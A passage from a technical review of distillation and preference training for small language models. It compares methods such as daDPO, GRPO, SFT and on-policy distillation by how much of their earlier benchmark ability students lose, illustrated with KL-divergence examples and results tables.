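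One reason may be that a model's probability for an answer is a poor measure of the answer's quality, because a common phrase gets a higher probability than an unusual one with the same meaning. Gu and colleagues therefore also showed the teacher all four answers as a multiple-choice question and used the probability it gave to each option. With this correction, PAD raised the Gemma student's length-controlled AlpacaEval score by 10 points, compared with only 2 without it. The DPO baseline also used the multiple-choice scores, while MiniLLM used the raw probabilities.

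The maths gains need some caution because UltraFeedback includes maths problems, so the students had practised the skill. Llama 3.2 3B's starting score on GSM8K is also 20 points below the 77.7 that Meta reports. Gu and colleagues must have prompted or marked it differently, and some of the later improvement may come from the model learning to give answers in a form their marking accepts. They did not test factual knowledge. The students were also already aligned, so the comparison leaves out any ability they lost during Google's or Meta's own alignment.

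### Almost no loss in Qwen2.5

Zhang and colleagues took about 50,000 prompts from ShareGPT and treated the 7B teacher's answer as better than the student's every time. Their method, daDPO, starts from the RLHF objective and adds a second penalty:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta_1\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]-\beta_2\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}]$$

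The first penalty is the usual one in DPO, and the second pulls the student toward the teacher, so setting $\beta_2$ to zero gives ordinary DPO. Removing the first penalty instead made training less stable, especially for a student with half its parameters pruned.

| Model and training | AlpacaEval | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B teacher | 93.08 | 74.2 | 82.4 |
| 1.5B before | 65.50 | 60.2 | 53.1 |
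| 1.5B, SFT on the teacher's answers | 74.35 | 60.3 | 53.1 |
| 1.5B, then DPO | 78.85 | 60.4 | 52.4 |
| 1.5B, then daDPO instead | 81.49 | 60.4 | 52.4 |
| 0.5B before | 37.82 | 46.7 | 31.8 |
| 0.5B, SFT on the teacher's answers | 41.15 | 46.6 | 34.2 |
| 0.5B, then DPO | 42.27 | 46.4 | 30.6 |
| 0.5B, then daDPO instead | 45.09 | 46.8 | 30.5 |

The 1.5B student gained 16 points on AlpacaEval, while its MMLU and GSM8K scores moved by less than a point. The largest drop from the starting scores was 1.3 points, on the smaller student's GSM8K, which is about the size of the noise. So distilled alignment can cause almost no measurable loss of capability, at least in models that have already been through one round of alignment. But ordinary DPO on the teacher's answers preserved capability just as well, and Zhang and colleagues didn't train a student without the teacher, so we can't tell from their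 data whether the teacher kept the loss small.

In a comparison on 300 new ShareGPT prompts, GPT-4o also preferred the 1.5B student to its teacher more often than the reverse, by a margin of 14% of all comparisons. But the student was 14 points behind its teacher on MMLU and 30 behind on GSM8K, and it also trailed on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. Training on one kind of prompt had made the student very good at writing answers that a judge prefers for that kind of prompt, without a comparable change in its knowledge.

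### How much larger the teacher should be

Zhang and colleagues trained the 0.5B student with 1.5B, 7B and 32B teachers. The student scored highest on AlpacaEval with the 7B teacher. The researchers suggest that the 1.5B model's answers weren't reliably better than the student's, while the 32B model wrote too differently from the student and was hardly better than the 7B at chat.

Gu and colleagues found the opposite for the largest teacher. Replacing Gemma 2 9B with the 27B model raised the 2B student's length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 49.6 to 56.0 and its Arena-Hard score from 60.0 to 69.9. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues' student had to imitate text by a model 64 times its size, while Gu and colleagues' teacher only judged answers that the student had written. A better teacher could therefore choose among those answers more accurately without requiring any that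 the student couldn't produce.

Size is also a crude measure of a teacher's quality. On the same AlpacaEval test, Llama 3.2 3B scored 33.6 with Llama 3.1 8B as its teacher and 52.0 with Gemma 2 9B. Gemma 2 9B is only slightly larger than Llama 3.1 8B, but it scored 18 points higher on the test itself. Gu and colleagues could use a teacher and student from different model families because their method compares whole answers, so the two models don't have to split text into the same tokens.

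The amount of training also matters. Song and Zheng describe a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues of distillation in pretraining. With the student's size and training data fixed, improving the teacher helped the student up to a point and then made it worse. With more training data, the best choice of teacher changed. Google reported something similar for Gemma 3, where the larger teacher gave better results only in longer runs. Neither study covered preference training, and both measured the finished student's ability, not how much of its earlier ability it kept.

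Developers can also use several teachers, for example one specialist in reasoning and another in following instructions. They then have to decide which teacher scores which answer and how much weight each skill gets. Song and Zheng report that good specialists don't automatically produce a student with all their strengths. Besides losing abilities its base model had, a student can lose what it learned from one teacher while training with the next.

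## Experiments on what a small model forgets outside the trained task

The strongest evidence against distillation comes from experiments that train a model on one new task, such as answering chemistry questions, and then test its other abilities. Models trained on the answers of a larger "teacher" model often lost much of their ability on other tasks, while models trained with rewards on their own answers lost little. One explanation is that training on a teacher's answers changes a model more than training with rewards does. Later experiments suggest that the learning rate and the choice of teacher matter at least as much. None of these studies used human preferences as the reward.

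### Rewards and written answers at equal accuracy

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on maths problems, chemistry questions or software tool use. They trained some copies with GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each question and training makes the better ones more likely. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. They trained other copies with SFT on correct written answers. DeepSeek's R1 wrote the maths answers and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers, so the copies trained on these answers were distilled from much larger models.

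Heavier training usually increases both learning and forgetting, so comparing one run of each method could be misleading. The researchers therefore trained dozens of copies with different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, IFEval and HumanEval.

At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old scores almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them. The loss was worst in maths, where even a small improvement on the new task came with a sharp drop in the old scores. In chemistry and tool use, most of the drop under SFT came as the model approached its highest accuracy. SFT on chemistry produced the same trade-off in larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

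Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether the lower scores only meant that the model formatted its answers differently. They compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means that the same paragraphs remain close to one another, the model trained with rewards scored 0.94 and the SFT model scored 0.56. SFT had evidently changed more than the formatting, though a changed representation doesn't necessarily mean lost knowledge.

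### How far each method moves the model

Many tasks have several correct answers, and a model can get full marks with any mixture of them. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three answers, and only the last two are correct.

| Training | First answer (wrong) | Second | Third | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Reward for any correct answer | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.69 |
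| Copying a teacher that always gives the second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Copying a teacher that always gives the third | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.61 |

The reward removes the wrong answer and leaves the other two in their old ratio of three to two. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is then

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.3}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.2}=\ln 2\approx 0.69$$

For the student that copies the third answer, it is $\ln(1/0.2)\approx 1.61$. Both students are always right, but the second has moved much farther because it has also stopped giving a correct answer that it used to give more often than the third.

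Shenfeld and colleagues prove that dropping the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives the smallest KL divergence of any distribution that is always right. They also prove that reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward reaches the closest such solution under idealized conditions, which neural networks don't fully meet. The solution SFT reaches depends on its training answers. A teacher that gave the second and third answers in a ratio of three to two would move the student no farther than the reward does.

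The researchers then tested whether this distance predicts forgetting. They trained a small image network to respond to a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity (odd or even), and measured how much it forgot about recognizing clothes. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in the network's forgetting, regardless of the training method, while measures of how much the parameters had changed explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, the curve based on KL divergence explained 71%.

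Their best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence in the other direction, from the old distribution to the new one. In the example above, it is infinite for both methods because neither trained model ever gives the first answer. If each model still gave that answer 2% of the time, and the copying student also gave the second answer 2% of the time, the values would be 1.27 with rewards and about 2.1 with copying. Rewards still give the lower value. In the image network, the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well.

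Two further tests with the image network matter most for distillation. In the first, the researchers calculated the correct set of answers for each image that was closest to the network's original ones. SFT on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the second, SFT on the outputs of a network trained with rewards matched that network's balance of learning and forgetting. So training on written answers does no special harm if they come from a source close to the student. R1's long maths solutions were probably far from what a 3B model would have written.

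### Answers from a larger model, and from the student itself

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found an even larger difference in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The SFT models learned from correct answers by Llama 3.3 70B, and the others used GRPO. The table shows the change in points on the trained task and the average change on the other tests, which included competition maths and two sets of safety questions.

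| Model and trained task | SFT: trained task | SFT: other tests | GRPO: trained task | GRPO: other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
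| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

Some of these losses are so large that they probably include more than forgetting. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after GRPO. The SFT model had probably begun to treat ordinary requests like number puzzles. If so, users still lose the ability, but a little more training might restore it.

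SFT on a model's own answers sometimes caused more forgetting than SFT on a larger model's answers. In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained each model with SFT on its own correct answers, sampled once before training. When trained on MMLU this way, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on the other tests, compared with 28.9 when trained on the 70B model's answers and only 0.3 with GRPO. When trained on IFEval, however, it lost 6.9 points with its own answers and 26.2 with the 70B model's.

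A model's own answers become out of date as training changes it. When Chen and colleagues collected new answers from the Qwen models before each pass through the data, SFT reached similar accuracy to GRPO with little or no extra forgetting. The KL penalty mattered less, since GRPO usually did about as well without it, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval.

These results only partly support the KL explanation. Across the two smallest models, larger KL divergence went with more forgetting, but the correlation was just 0.52. After training on MMLU, Llama 3.2 1B showed lower KL divergence with its own answers than with the 70B model's (39.3 compared with 48.4), but it forgot more with its own answers.

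Chen and colleagues use bell curves to illustrate a possible reason why reinforcement learning protects old skills even though reverse KL tends to drop some of the alternatives. A model made of a single curve has to move it to learn something new, and it lost slightly more of its old range under reverse KL than under forward KL. A model with separate curves for old and new behavior could move the new one and leave the old one alone, and in that case reverse KL preserved more than forward KL. When they placed the new target farther away, reverse KL caused forgetting too.

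### A company assistant with its earlier self as teacher

Reinforcement learning is poor at teaching a model new facts. Thinking Machines faced this problem when it wanted Qwen3-8B to know the company's internal documents and still behave like an assistant. It trained the model on the documents, sometimes mixed with chat data that Qwen3-8B had written itself, and measured the model's IFEval score and its knowledge of the company.

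| Training | Company questions | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The model learned the most facts when trained on documents alone, but its IFEval score nearly halved. Adding chat data prevented most of that loss, though no mixture prevented all of it. With LoRA, the model learned less and its IFEval score still fell.

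The teacher in the last step was Qwen3-8B as it was before the document training. It scored the student's answers to general chat prompts unrelated to the company. This restored most of the student's lost ability to follow instructions. The student's score on knowledge of the company also rose, from 36% to 41%. The distillation prompts contained no new company facts, so the student had probably become better at answering questions.

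This is good evidence that on-policy distillation can repair forgetting, but it provides little evidence about learning from a larger model. The teacher was an earlier version of the student, so learning to match it also moved the student back toward its starting point. Chat data from Qwen3-32B, a larger model in the same family, preserved chat ability less well than Qwen3-8B's own answers did.

Thinking Machines also ran SFT on Qwen3-32B using only the model's own responses. IFEval scores fell at every practical learning rate, even though the model already produces such text. The company attributes this to finite batches, which always differ slightly from the model's true probabilities. The first update therefore changes the model a little, the remaining responses then come from an earlier version of the model, and the error grows. A fixed teacher that scores fresh responses avoids this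 because it keeps training the student toward the same target.

### Sampling from the student doesn't change the target

On-policy and off-policy distillation differ in who writes the text, but both push the student toward the teacher's probabilities. In the example with three answers, a teacher that almost always gives the third will move the student to nearly the same distribution under either method, with a KL divergence near 1.61. Using student-written text changes where the teacher's corrections apply, but it doesn't bring the teacher's preferred answer any closer to the student's.

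Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested this with self-distillation. The teacher was the same model with a correct solution added to its prompt, and it guided every token that the student wrote without seeing the solution. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on maths, science, tool use and programming, one after another, and compared self-distillation with GRPO. These are some of the scores after all four stages:

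| Training | Average of ten tests | AIME (competition maths) | BFCL (tool use) | MMLU-Redux (corrected MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 32.7 | 76.3 | 86.0 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 57.3 | 81.3 | 88.7 |
| Self-distillation, fixed teacher | 52.6 | 34.4 | 11.3 | 84.2 |
| Self-distillation, teacher follows the student | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Self-distillation scored 56.4 on AIME after the maths stage, compared with 44.7 for GRPO, but it lost nearly all of that gain in later stages. With a fixed teacher, broad academic knowledge fell by less than 2 points, while tool use almost disappeared.

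The run in the last row broke down completely. Each training step in that run moved the teacher's parameters 5% of the way toward the student's. When the third task required a different answer format, the model began endlessly repeating the formatting command it had used for final answers in maths and science. The parameter updates had passed this behaviour from the student to the teacher, and training against the teacher then reinforced it in the student.

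Wang and colleagues also prove why a teacher can cause extra movement. Of all the distributions that are right as often as the teacher, one is closest to the starting model. The teacher's extra KL divergence equals its KL divergence from that closest distribution, so it is zero only if the two are the same. In the three-answer example, the extra is $1.61-0.69=0.92$, which is also $\ln(1/0.4)$, the divergence of the always-third teacher from the 0.6 and 0.4 distribution. A teacher shown one particular solution will tend to favor that solution's steps and phrasing even when others would work as well.

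The experiment is less conclusive than the proof because self-distillation used a learning rate ten times that of GRPO. Some scores also reflect answer format. In a second model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GRPO training on science questions raised the MMLU-Redux score from 57.6 to 86.5. A short GRPO run can't have taught the model that much general knowledge, so the model must have learned to answer in a format that the test accepted.

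After the maths stage, the researchers averaged the parameters of the original model and the self-distilled one, which undid part of the damage. The GPQA score rose from 58.7 to 62.3, close to the original model's 62.9, while the AIME score fell from 56.4 to 51.7. This supports the suspicion that model merging, which Google used for Gemma 2, may account for some of the ability that distilled models appear to retain.

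### How much the learning rate explains

The best-controlled comparison of teacher-written and student-written text found almost no difference in forgetting. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) distilled 8B Llama teachers into a 1B Llama student on medical, scientific and arithmetic tasks. They separately varied who wrote the text, the KL direction and the learning rate, ran three random seeds for each combination, and tested forgetting on seven other benchmarks.

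At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the average on those benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, but at $5\times10^{-5}$ it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Across a range of learning rates on the arithmetic task, teacher-written text caused slightly less forgetting than student-written text in nearly every matched comparison. Students trained with forward KL did about as well on the new tasks at the lower rate as at the higher one, averaging between 71% and 73% with either source of text. Experiments with Qwen students gave similar results.

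Off-policy distillation can therefore teach a small model a new task with almost no loss of its other abilities. But the learning rate can't explain all the earlier losses. Shenfeld and colleagues included $10^{-5}$ among their SFT settings, and Chen and colleagues used only $5\times10^{-6}$ for the 8B Llama model that lost 38.5 points. These rates were not unusually high, though the same rate can have somewhat different effects in different models and setups.

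Much of the remaining difference may come from how much the teacher differs from the student. Piskorz and colleagues used teachers from the student's own family, and those teachers' answers averaged about 100 tokens. R1 came from another developer and wrote long solutions. In a test with answers averaging 622 tokens, the learning rate still determined how much the student forgot, but that test had one run per setting and used a teacher from the same family.

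Student-written text did help preserve one aspect of the student's style, the language it answered in. Piskorz and colleagues instructed a teacher to reason in Spanish and trained students on English questions. With student-written text and reverse KL, the student mostly kept answering in English, while the other three combinations produced students that switched almost entirely to Spanish. When the student had begun in English, the teacher still assigned reasonable probability to English continuations, so training put little pressure on the student to switch.

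The direction of KL may affect forgetting in other settings. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that two students, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, both fell below their starting scores on IFEval and Arena-Hard when trained on multi-step tasks with forward KL. This suggests that reverse KL helps preserve general ability.

*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) gives a simpler example of how much the strength of training matters. Nie trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base on GSM8K and used MMLU and TruthfulQA to check what it retained. One SFT run was mild and another was deliberately aggressive, and each resulting model then served as a teacher for on-policy distillation.

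| Training | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.8 | 43.6 | 30.0 |
| Mild SFT | 51.2 | 44.4 | 29.5 |
| Aggressive SFT | 42.0 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| On-policy distillation from the mild model | 51.2 | 43.4 | 29.0 |
| On-policy distillation from the aggressive model | 46.6 | 43.0 | 27.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.2 | 44.2 | 29.0 |

The model trained with mild SFT learned more maths than the one trained with reinforcement learning and forgot no more. The damaged model's student did better than its teacher on all three tests. This supports the idea that a student needn't inherit all of its teacher's faults when the teacher only guides text that the student began. But this student also learned from short continuations that the teacher wrote. When Nie used only the teacher's next-token probabilities, the student's GSM8K score collapsed to 4.0.

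By a rough measure based on word use, the aggressive SFT model and its student had moved equally far from the base model, yet the SFT model lost four times as much on the two retention tests. This doesn't refute Shenfeld and colleagues' account, because they used KL divergence instead. With one small model and one reported run per method, most of the smaller differences in the table could be noise.

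### From new tasks to alignment training

Most of these experiments started with aligned models and taught them a checkable skill, whereas alignment training usually starts with a base model and teaches it what people prefer. The argument from KL divergence is weaker for alignment training because the rewards are different. A checker gives all correct answers the same score, so a model can keep the relative probabilities it already assigned to them, but a reward model gives almost every answer a different score.

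Suppose the three answers from the earlier example had rewards of 0, 1 and 1.2. Without a KL penalty, the best solution would always give the third answer, as the distant teacher does, with a KL divergence of 1.61. With a penalty of $\beta=0.1$, the best solution would give the second answer a probability of 0.17 and the third 0.83, with a divergence of 1.09. This is still well above the 0.69 for a reward that counts both answers as equally correct. Direct training on preferences can therefore move a model much farther than training with a checker.

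RLHF has also caused the kind of loss that these experiments associate with SFT. It lowered InstructGPT's scores on reading and translation. Reinforcement learning on checked answers can cause forgetting too, and it accounted for most of the MMLU loss in the copy that He and colleagues trained without a teacher.

The retention tests may also understate how much models forget under reinforcement learning. Neither Shenfeld and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues included a test of free recall such as TriviaQA, on which Yao and colleagues found large losses in two models trained only with checkable rewards.

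Two results bear more directly on alignment. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, a part of what alignment is meant to teach, SFT on a larger model's answers lowered the scores of both 7B and 8B models more than GRPO did. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained on correct and incorrect answers from other models using SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model, and found about as much forgetting as with SFT. Zephyr learned from other models' answers in a similar way, but its DPO stage had a reference model to limit how far it drifted.

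Losses were smaller in ordinary chat training, however. Zephyr lost only a few points on MMLU, and Zhang and colleagues' Qwen2.5 students hardly changed after SFT on a larger model's chat answers. Those answers covered many subjects and came from a model in the same family, so learning from them probably required much less change than learning from thousands of number puzzles or R1's long solutions.
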